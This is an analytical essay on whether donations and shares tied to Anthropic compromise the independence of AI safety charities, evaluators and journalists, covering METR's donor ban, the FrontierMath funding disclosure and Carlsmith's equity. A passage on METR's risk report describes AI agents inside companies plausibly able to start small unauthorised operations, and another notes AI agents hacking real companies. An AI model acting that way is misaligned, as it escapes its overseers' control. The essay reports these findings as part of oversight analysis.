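Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) is more about power than profit. It points out that AI company employees have asked the White House to slow their own companies down. Once those employees are rich, it predicts, they are "likely to take matters into their own hands" by funding a few groups such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. This is a reasonable worry about unelected donors, but it fits badly with Bass's theory of a scheme to enrich the companies, because these employees want the government to hold their employers back.

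Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI industry watchdog, argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the accusation because they want AI left unregulated. He admits that well-funded groups are trying hard to publicise the risks of AI and that people should be sceptical of them too. We can't use either side's motives to judge whether the accusation is true or whether AI is dangerous.

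Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suspects that effective altruists brought some of the attacks on themselves by focusing on gaining influence. He thinks their attackers are acting in bad faith, but asked why they single out effective altruists instead of people who work on AI ethics. He also asked why SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, caused such a fight when people barely discussed far more burdensome bills. Another participant answered that the attackers choose whatever target will help them win.

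#### Anthropic's own political spending

The best evidence that Anthropic money pays for advocacy of regulation is the company's support for Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards and is not an effective altruist charity. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it was giving the group another $20 million, which brought its total support to $40 million. Critics can reasonably ask whether those safeguards would suit Anthropic. But Anthropic announced the gifts itself, so explaining them doesn't require a theory about Moskovitz's foundation.

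Journalists whom Bass counts as part of the machine have covered this spending critically. He names the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the first $20 million came with restrictions, which Anthropic disclosed only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. A week later, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised the pro-regulation campaign groups. Public First Action sends money to three of these groups, and Anthropic was its only publicly disclosed donor. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so a recipient of Moskovitz's money was publishing critical coverage of both Anthropic and its political allies.

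Bass is right that spending on AI safety has risen along with Anthropic's value. But AI systems have also become much more capable, and AI agents have hacked real companies, so one would expect more warnings anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before Anthropic existed.

### The groups that want a halt

If the alarm were meant to help Anthropic, the most alarmed groups should want laws that Anthropic could live with. They want almost the opposite:

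| Organisation | Aim | Size | Main known donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | An international pause in AI development | About $440,000 a year and three staff | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Future of Life Institute, individuals |
| MIRI | An end to the race to superintelligence | $6.5 million spent in 2024 | Moskovitz, Survival and Flourishing Fund, one anonymous donor |
| Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Received cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million in 2021 | Vitalik Buterin |
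| ControlAI | Binding limits on superintelligence | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic's share price depends on investors' hopes for far more powerful models, which these groups want governments to forbid. Their campaigns could still help Anthropic if alarmed politicians passed something much weaker than a ban, such as compulsory testing. Elmore herself argues that calls for a pause make weaker safety measures easier to pass. But she would regard those measures as progress towards a pause, and a company that hoped to benefit from them would be taking a considerable risk.

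The donors in the table are also evidence against the claim that recipients go easy on AI companies. Elmore says that PauseAI US has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so one of Anthropic's first investors has helped pay for a campaign to stop the company's work. The Future of Life Institute is weaker evidence about the effect of AI wealth, because most of its known money came from cryptocurrency. It is willing to criticise Anthropic, as one would expect of a group that doesn't need money from the company's shareholders.

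The differences in funding are harder to defend. Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research would fund PauseAI US for about 80 years, and its $160 million grant to Resolution would fund it for more than 360. PauseAI US once reported raising $100,000 from a fundraiser, over a third of a year's costs. Elmore says PauseAI US is not particularly short of money for a young organisation, and that having many donors makes it healthier than charities that depend on Open Philanthropy. Still, one might expect a movement that considers AI an extinction risk to spend more on asking the public to stop it.

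### Grants refused and withdrawn

Elmore does not say what reasons Open Philanthropy gave her in 2023, so it is hard to judge whether they were nonsensical. A reader of her post suggested a more ordinary explanation, that people disagree about whether a pause movement would work, how much good researchers can do inside AI companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. Elmore replied that the disagreement went deeper, because most effective altruists rejected a pause out of concern for their reputation and access in the industry. She also complained that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then dismissed them for being small.

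The financial motive was weak at the time. In spring 2023 investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion, so Moskovitz and Tuna's stake was probably worth less than $100 million, or under 1% of their wealth. They would have had little reason to protect that stake by rejecting a good way of preventing human extinction. Personal ties, such as Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president, are a more plausible source of bias. But honest doubt about protests would explain a refusal just as well, and Elmore's evidence doesn't show which was the cause.

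Coefficient Giving may have a blind spot about PauseAI US, and it has acknowledged that its judgement might be at fault. In October 2025, according to Transformer, it wrote that it held a concentrated share of AI safety funding and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots".

The clearest case of a withdrawn grant is Lightcone Infrastructure, which lost access to Good Ventures' money in 2024. Moskovitz attributed this to what he felt responsible for, while Lightcone's chief executive attributed it to reputation. Neither blamed Anthropic. Together, the two cases suggest that donors can withdraw funding because of their tastes and friendships, even when a share price plays no part.

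#### What Anthropic's staff might support

Future donors may be less willing than Tallinn to fund such groups. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) reports that six of Anthropic's current staff and none of its leaders had signed. Five people from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI had signed.

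Nine months later, many more signed the milder appeal to the White House that Pirate Wires described. By 28 July 2026, 533 people from Anthropic had signed it, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan. The comparison is rough because much had happened in between, and it is much easier to sign something your chief executive has signed. But it suggests that Anthropic's new donors would rather fund work on a coordinated slowdown of the whole industry than campaigns to ban what their company is building.

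### What grantees said when Anthropic listed

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

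Three of the signatories matter most here:

- Nate Soares is the president of MIRI, which had received $10 million from Moskovitz earlier in the year.
- Geoffrey Irving is the chief scientist of Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever.
- Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which he and Tallinn co-founded.

If money from Moskovitz or Tallinn bought silence about Anthropic, we would expect these people to have kept quiet. Instead, they released their statement in a week when it could do particular harm to Anthropic's shareholders. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) explicitly linked the statement to the upcoming sale of shares.

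Their signatures are limited evidence of independence. All three already had their money or could get it elsewhere. Moskovitz criticised Anthropic a day later, so they were hardly defying him. We also can't tell from a list of signatories who wanted to sign but was worried about a grant. Anthropic's staff will be a different kind of donor, since many would take such a statement personally.

Some signatories have interests of their own, and attacking Anthropic was no sacrifice for them. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, has advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that a co-founder of xAI and a co-founder of Hugging Face also signed, as did people who want AI built as fast as possible.

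The charges also make it hard to accuse the signatories of working for Anthropic. CAIS says the company weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February by dropping its promises to pause on its own, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories also accuse it of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". These critics agree with Bass that Anthropic wants rules that suit it, but they think the result is too little safety, while he thinks it is too much alarm. If even calling a company dangerous counts as advertising because it makes the product sound powerful, then no criticism could count against the theory that all alarm is advertising.

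Other critics have been harsher. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and show that a careful company could also succeed commercially.

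### What the donors say

On the day of the listing, Moskovitz called on Anthropic and its rivals to slow down. He had also written several social media posts worrying that AI was advancing too quickly for society to control, according to a New York Times report that Matrice Jacobine quotes. He risked less of his own money than it seems, because he and Tuna had given their shares to a nonprofit almost two years earlier. But if that nonprofit still held them, a 10% fall in Anthropic's price would have reduced their value by between about $400 million and $1.2 billion, and he presumably cared about losing that money for charity.

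His gift to MIRI is better evidence than talk, because he made it months before the listing, when bad publicity could still have affected the price.

Tallinn, who wants legal limits on AI development, has more to lose personally. One very rough estimate puts his Anthropic shares at $2 billion to $6 billion. If that is right, a law that halved the company's value would cost him $1 billion to $3 billion. His grants to MIRI and PauseAI US are consistent with his stated views.

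He has been fairly frank about the tension. He describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, but he accepts that critics have a point if investing is treated as a rule for everyone who reasons as he does. A hundred safety-minded investors refusing to buy shares might make a difference, even if one refusing may not. When asked whether the safety work he funded had made up for the progress his investments helped along, he agreed that this was uncertain. He said the fund's advisers often argue about whether a project does more good than harm.

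Alexander Berger has denied that Coefficient Giving is the "Anthropic Foundation". Asked about the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, he told Smith that Coefficient Giving doesn't have "the same personal stakes" in it as others do. He also said that you don't necessarily want AI companies regulating themselves. His denial is fair about where the money has come from, but Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic make the claim about personal stakes less convincing. Berger also said he had basically no idea how much Anthropic's staff would give, because they are "just a bunch of individuals", but if they become his main donors, he will have to defend his denial again.

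### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-documented problem involved money that came directly from an AI company. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. It kept nearly all of the problems secret so that models could not learn the answers in training. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, up from about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

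Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI held back. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that Epoch AI had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around o3's launch, and that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the problems was only verbal.

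Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise or that Epoch AI altered a result. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, far below the one OpenAI had advertised. It suggested innocent reasons for the gap, such as OpenAI using more computing power and a different set of problems. Epoch AI would not have published that score if it had wanted to please its client at any cost.

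The money affected what Epoch AI told people about its funding, but apparently not what it reported about the model. The secrecy still did harm, because any mathematician who would have refused to help OpenAI had no chance to do so, and readers of OpenAI's announcement could not take into account that the company had commissioned the test. Epoch AI signed a contract with a secrecy clause even though Coefficient Giving supplied most of its donations at the time. A company can demand such a clause because it is buying something, while an Anthropic employee who makes a donation has much less opportunity to demand one. An anonymous gift could still leave readers equally uninformed.

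### Testing the "Moloch" predictions

In the Effective Altruism Forum essay comparing this funding to Moloch, the first prediction for the five years from spring 2026 is that Anthropic equity will supply more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits. The percentage was probably far lower in 2025. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy spent an estimated $460 million on AI safety that year, and Tallinn's fund recommended about $29 million for work on AI. Even if all of Tallinn's money had come from Anthropic shares, it would have been about 6% of the total. The percentage would be higher if the nonprofit that received Moskovitz's shares sold some of them to pay for grants.

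The share could rise quickly. Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation together may spend about $1.25 billion on AI safety in 2026. If that continued and other sources stayed small, Anthropic's shareholders would have to add about $830 million a year to reach 40%. How likely that is depends mainly on how fast staff spend their pledges and the company's match:

| Yearly payout by staff | Total given each year | Share that must go to AI safety |
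|---|---|---|
| 20% | $11.9 billion | 7% |
| 5% | $3.0 billion | 28% |
| 1.5% | $0.9 billion | 93% |

These figures assume that staff honour 90% of their pledges at the listing price. At the highest payout, the prediction would almost certainly come true if AI safety groups could spend the money. At the lowest, it would almost certainly fail unless the founders made up the difference. If Coefficient Giving started funding its AI safety grants from the couple's old Anthropic shares, the figure could pass 40% even if no employees gave anything.

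The second prediction is that groups whose published work recommends binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the field. So far, two such groups have had different results. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants are nearly tripling in 2026, while PauseAI US planned a budget in line with the year before, although Elmore hoped to raise $1 million. But MIRI raised $16.3 million in a few months, two and a half times what it spent in 2024. Without Moskovitz's donation, it would have raised $6.3 million. A single donor could therefore determine whether the prediction appears correct.

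The essay also predicts that METR will grow more slowly than evaluators more aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds large amounts of government or other non-industry money. This will be hard to judge, because people who disagree about Anthropic will also disagree about which evaluators are aligned with it. The writer says what would prove the argument wrong: more than half of AI safety funding coming from outside the industry, and findings by the funded groups that lead to binding limits on Anthropic. The first condition was probably met in 2025 if Moskovitz's Facebook money counts as outside money. The second will depend on legislators as much as on the groups' donors.

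## Which safeguards protect independence from AI donors, and how far do they reach?

METR, which tests AI models, now refuses gifts from anyone who works at a leading AI company, so an Anthropic employee can't reward or punish it by giving or withholding donations. But the ban doesn't cover people who only invest in Anthropic, and METR still needs the companies' permission to examine their unreleased models.

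### What recipients refuse

METR's rule used to be looser. In an earlier appeal for donations in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual AI company employees, except senior decision-makers, but wanted such gifts to stay below half of its funding. By March 2026 it had also ruled out people it worked with directly on major risk decisions. METR now bans all donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, meaning those that build the most advanced models. The words "at the direction of" cover an employee who puts shares into a donor-advised fund and recommends a grant to METR from there.

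The ban could cost METR large donations. Participants in Anthropic's donation programme have pledged nearly $9 million each on average, and the company's match for longer-serving staff would raise that to about $35 million. One such employee could give METR roughly what Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research. METR competes with AI companies for researchers, and Barnes wrote that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree.

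| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Money from their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it, but uses free model access | Refuses it |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Epoch AI | Accepts it for contract work | No stated ban; names donors of $70,000 or more |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Unclear | No published policy in March 2026 |

The entries for Tarbell and the last three groups come from Transformer, which Tarbell publishes. Tarbell also refuses anonymous gifts of more than $10,000, according to its fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Without that limit, an AI company employee could get around the ban by giving anonymously. MIRI, by contrast, accepted $2.9 million from one anonymous donor in early 2026.

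Epoch AI takes money from companies and tries to control the terms. Before accepting work, it asks whether it can publish the results and whether it will have full editorial independence. It also aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors don't subsidise its clients. These terms do more to protect its conclusions than to ensure that readers know who is paying. In the FrontierMath affair, Epoch AI was free to publish an unflattering score but could not at first name its client, OpenAI. It now promises to disclose sponsorship and data access, and it still works for OpenAI.

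### Tracing METR's money one step back

METR's donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that owns part of Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025), private investments added about $830 million to the firm's trading revenue in the third quarter of 2025, the vast majority of it from Anthropic. METR also receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, is an Anthropic shareholder. The ban doesn't cover any of these donations or grants, because neither Tallinn nor Jane Street's traders work for an AI company.

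Pooled funds are a harder case. METR has received money from the Astralis Foundation and from funds run by Longview Philanthropy, and Transformer expects both funders to benefit from donations by Anthropic's staff. An Anthropic employee could give to a Longview fund without naming a recipient, and Longview could then choose METR. Because the employee wouldn't have directed the grant, METR's published wording seems to allow it, unless Longview keeps such donations separate.

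How much this matters depends on the kind of influence. A Jane Street trader has no colleagues at Anthropic to defend and little reason to take a critical report personally, though a fall in Anthropic's share price might still shrink the trader's bonus. METR's ban addresses donors who might take offence, but does little about budgets that depend on a share price. Extending the ban to everyone who owns Anthropic shares would be almost impossible, because the company now trades publicly and many pension savers will soon own a little of it through index funds.

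METR's list of donors makes it hard to believe Kevin Bass's claim that METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did. The list includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on it, though METR says it has many other supporters. METR doesn't list amounts, so outsiders can't work out what fraction of its budget ultimately depends on Anthropic.

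### Dependence on access

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still need their cooperation. In early 2026 METR studied whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information. In return, each company could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would keep the withdrawal secret.

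In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote that its need for strong working relationships affected the project's design and some smaller judgement calls, including which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

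METR stands by its findings, which were worrying. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations, though not to make them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. Still, this case is the best first-hand evidence that an AI safety evaluator has softened its public account of AI companies, and the softening had nothing to do with donations.

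Common standards could help, because a company would find it harder to demand special terms from one evaluator if every evaluator refused them. METR's staff contributed to one such standard, AEF-1, which covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). A law requiring companies to give evaluators access would go further, since a company could no longer threaten to withhold it.

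### Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires an outside review only if the report both covers models that can greatly speed up AI research and leaves important information out of its public version. Reviewers see a nearly complete version and have 30 days to comment publicly. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct freely.

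Under the policy, Anthropic must choose reviewers who meet these conditions:

- The reviewing organisation has no financial interest in Anthropic.
- The people doing the review, and everyone above them in their organisation, have no financial interest in it either.
- None of those people has a family member, romantic partner or housemate at Anthropic.
- The reviewers have good reasons to be candid, so their success should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

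Open Philanthropy's judgement of OpenAI in 2017 would have failed this test, because Holden Karnofsky shared a house with two of OpenAI's researchers. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers, and it can also request a review itself (Anthropic).

The rule clearly excludes a reviewer who owns Anthropic shares. Epoch AI invests some of its savings in AI stocks, so it might have to check its portfolio before qualifying. The rule is less clear about donations. A group that received a third of its income from Anthropic's staff would own no part of the company, but could lose that income by publishing a harsh review. Anthropic could reject the group for lacking good reasons to be candid, but the policy's only example is a team that depends "entirely" on AI companies, which would not describe a group with even a little other income.

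Karnofsky raised this problem himself when explaining why Anthropic had not committed to outside reviews sooner. He said Anthropic wanted reviewers with no connections that could even look like a conflict of interest. He wrote that this would be difficult because many of Anthropic's staff have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to do the reviews. He also thought government agencies would be reluctant to comment publicly on particular companies.

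If Anthropic applied his standard strictly, no safety group that accepted money from Anthropic staff could review the company's work. Generous giving by staff could therefore leave Anthropic with very few reviewers. METR's ban helps it stay eligible, and it had already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. Anthropic's rule doesn't cover ordinary friendships, probably because covering them would exclude much of the field.

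### Joe Carlsmith's shares

After Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to work on Claude's character, a reader asked why he was comfortable accepting shares. The reader argued that someone in his position might conclude that a model was unsafe to train further or release, and should make sure that saying so would not cost him a fortune.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Shares could bias his judgement, or make the best choice for him different from the best choice for the world. He didn't want that conflict to make his work increase the danger from AI. He accepted that refusing the shares would largely solve the problem, though someone with only a salary may also avoid annoying an employer.

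But he was not willing to turn down so much money lightly. He could donate some of it, and it would also give him security and let him pay for his own projects and help his family. He openly gave weight to these personal reasons as well as the altruistic ones. He guessed that many people with effective altruist values should be glad that Anthropic's staff had not refused their shares, depending on how much the staff donate and where. He decided to accept the shares for now, keep discussing it with colleagues and friends, and give up the shares later if that came to seem right.

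Giving up the shares becomes more expensive as Anthropic grows, which weakens this plan. Shares worth $1 million at Anthropic's autumn 2025 valuation would have been worth about $8 million when the company listed a year later, before dilution. Carlsmith would also be making the decision under the same conflict of interest that worried him. A rule written in advance, such as selling if he ever gained a say over model releases, would depend less on his judgement at the time.

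Carlsmith's options affect different people. Suppose an employee owns $10 million of Anthropic shares and then recommends delaying a model, which lowers the price by 10%:

| What the employee did beforehand | Employee's loss | Charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all the shares | $1 million | None |
| Gave 80% to a fund that kept them | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Gave 80% to a fund that sold them | $200,000 | None |
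| Sold everything and bought other investments | None | None |

An employee who gives shares away loses most of the personal motive to protect their value, as Moskovitz and Tuna did with their transfer, but may still care about what the charities would lose if the price fell. Selling all the shares removes both motives, but it would forfeit Anthropic's match, which could add up to $24 million to an $8 million gift. Most staff also can't sell until the lock-up ends, and those who stay will usually keep receiving new shares.

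Carlsmith also considered whether Anthropic could pay all its staff, or only its safety staff, in cash instead of shares while keeping their total pay the same. He thought paying safety staff less would be worse, because good researchers who also care about money might choose to work on making AI more capable instead. For safety staff, keeping total pay the same but paying it in cash looks like the best of these options. It would not help with the company's leaders, who own far more shares and have the final say over what it releases.

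### Disclosure and recusal

People who keep a conflict of interest can disclose it or recuse themselves from the decisions it affects. Karnofsky defended disclosure before he joined Anthropic, when he was advising on safety standards for AI companies. He pointed out that much of the advice on standards would come from the companies' own staff, and argued that they shouldn't be excluded from the conversation because of their conflicts. He is right that the discussion would lack much of the best technical knowledge without them, but recusal would only keep them from making the final decision, not from contributing to the discussion.

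Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* combines both approaches. A reporter whose spouse works at an AI company may not cover that company directly. Staff may own broad index funds, but not shares in individual companies they cover or funds that specialise in AI. The cost falls mostly on the journalists, who have missed the large gains from these investments in the past few years.

These rules also have gaps. A reporter married to an Anthropic employee could still write about OpenAI, with a disclosure, even though the reporter's household might benefit from bad news for OpenAI. Transformer doesn't disclose friendships. It says its funders have no say in its stories, but it depends on their money to publish them.

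When Tarbell funds reporters at other newsrooms, disclosure of its donors has to pass through both Tarbell and the newsroom to reach readers. Tarbell pays young reporters to work at established news organisations, and Time has had four of them, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Tarbell's past donors include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute (Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*). Its director, Cillian Crosson, told the Washington Examiner that reporters and their newsrooms have complete autonomy from Tarbell.

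The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that NBC told readers about the Future of Life Institute's support for Tarbell. That disclosure was good practice and took one sentence. But few readers would know that Tallinn co-founded the institute and owns Anthropic shares. A longer disclosure that mentioned the shares might also mislead readers, since faster AI development would raise the shares' value, yet the institute campaigns against it.

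### More funders

Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in early 2025 that many AI safety organisations got roughly 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving wanted more funders partly because of its own blind spots and partly because it thought the opportunities it recommended to outside donors typically did two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. One reason is that a private foundation can't pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying, while an individual donor can fund both.

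New donors reduce dependence less if they give through Coefficient Giving's own multi-donor funds. For example, a group with a $10 million budget might get $8 million from Good Ventures on Coefficient Giving's advice. If Anthropic's staff replace $4 million of that by giving through one of these funds, Good Ventures' share of the budget drops from 80% to 40%. But Coefficient Giving's staff still control 80% of the budget, and $4 million now depends on people whose wealth follows Anthropic's share price.

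A pooled fund protects the groups it supports from individual donors. An AI company employee who is angry about one group's critical report can stop giving to the fund, but can't easily take money away from that group alone. Pooled funds are therefore a reasonable choice for groups that expect to annoy their donors, provided they trust the people who run the fund.

Government money is the most obvious alternative to AI wealth. METR already gets some from Britain's AI Security Institute and from a contract with the European AI Office. Civil servants have no AI company shares to protect, but a government that hopes to attract AI companies may not welcome bad news about them. Alexander Berger also argued that philanthropy can build safeguards faster than governments can, and noted that the American and British government institutes have struggled to keep their staff (TNW).

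#### Endowments and small donors

An endowment would give a group much more freedom. To cover its 2024 spending of $6.5 million from investments that paid out 5% a year, MIRI would need $130 million. If an Anthropic founder donated that amount in shares, then once MIRI had sold them, the founder could no longer threaten to cut off its funding, and a fall in Anthropic's share price would not affect MIRI. It might then be freer than a group that had to ask a donor with no AI shares for a new grant every year.

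The same $130 million could instead pay for 20 years of work at the 2024 rate, or for a much larger organisation over five years. People who expect dangerous AI soon may not want to commit so much money to an endowment. An endowment also removes donors' only means of stopping a group that does poor work, which is presumably why large endowments for young organisations are rare.

Small donors each have little power over a group, but most AI safety groups can't raise enough from them. One Tarbell appeal had a goal of $400,000, and its page recorded $42,428 from two supporters, even though another donor had offered to match up to $200,000. Even MIRI, one of the oldest organisations in the field, raised less than a third of a year's spending from individual donors in its 2025 fundraiser. METR's *Why donate?* presents a wide range of independent donors as a way to keep its evaluations trustworthy,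 though the supporters it names are mostly foundations, funds and rich individuals.

### Who advises the new donors

Anthropic's staff could make the field's funding more varied if they reached their own conclusions about what to support. But few have the time to do this or experience judging grants. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving estimated in spring 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world were seriously evaluating AI safety grants. If hundreds of new donors ask the same few dozen people for advice, their money could go to the same groups for the same reasons.

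On the Effective Altruism Forum, a fundraiser who works with large donors to animal charities argued for relying on advisers anyway. A charity gains by pitching directly to Anthropic's staff, but everyone loses if all charities do it. About 2,650 people take part in the company's donation programme. If 200 charities each approached all of them, they would make 530,000 pitches. If each charity applied to five funds instead, they would write 1,000 applications.

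The fundraiser also worried about honesty. People seeking money sometimes ask a rich acquaintance for advice when they want a grant, or describe a project in terms of whatever the donor already cares about. An employee who wonders which guests at a party are about to ask for money may stop trusting any of them. Most of the employees the fundraiser had spoken to preferred to find a fund manager they trusted. The fundraiser's employer, Senterra Funders, works with such donors and could benefit if others took this advice, but that doesn't change the arithmetic.

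A reader objected that there are too few funds and that the people running them think too much alike. The AI funds in particular seemed to this reader to coordinate heavily, and sending most donations through them would concentrate power in a few dozen people. The reader preferred something like FTX's regranting programme, which gave many people their own budgets to give away. That would make it harder for one adviser's blind spot to spread to the whole field. Another participant, who funds animal charities and had almost received one of those FTX grants, also wanted more experiments of this kind, but guessed that they would waste a lot of money.
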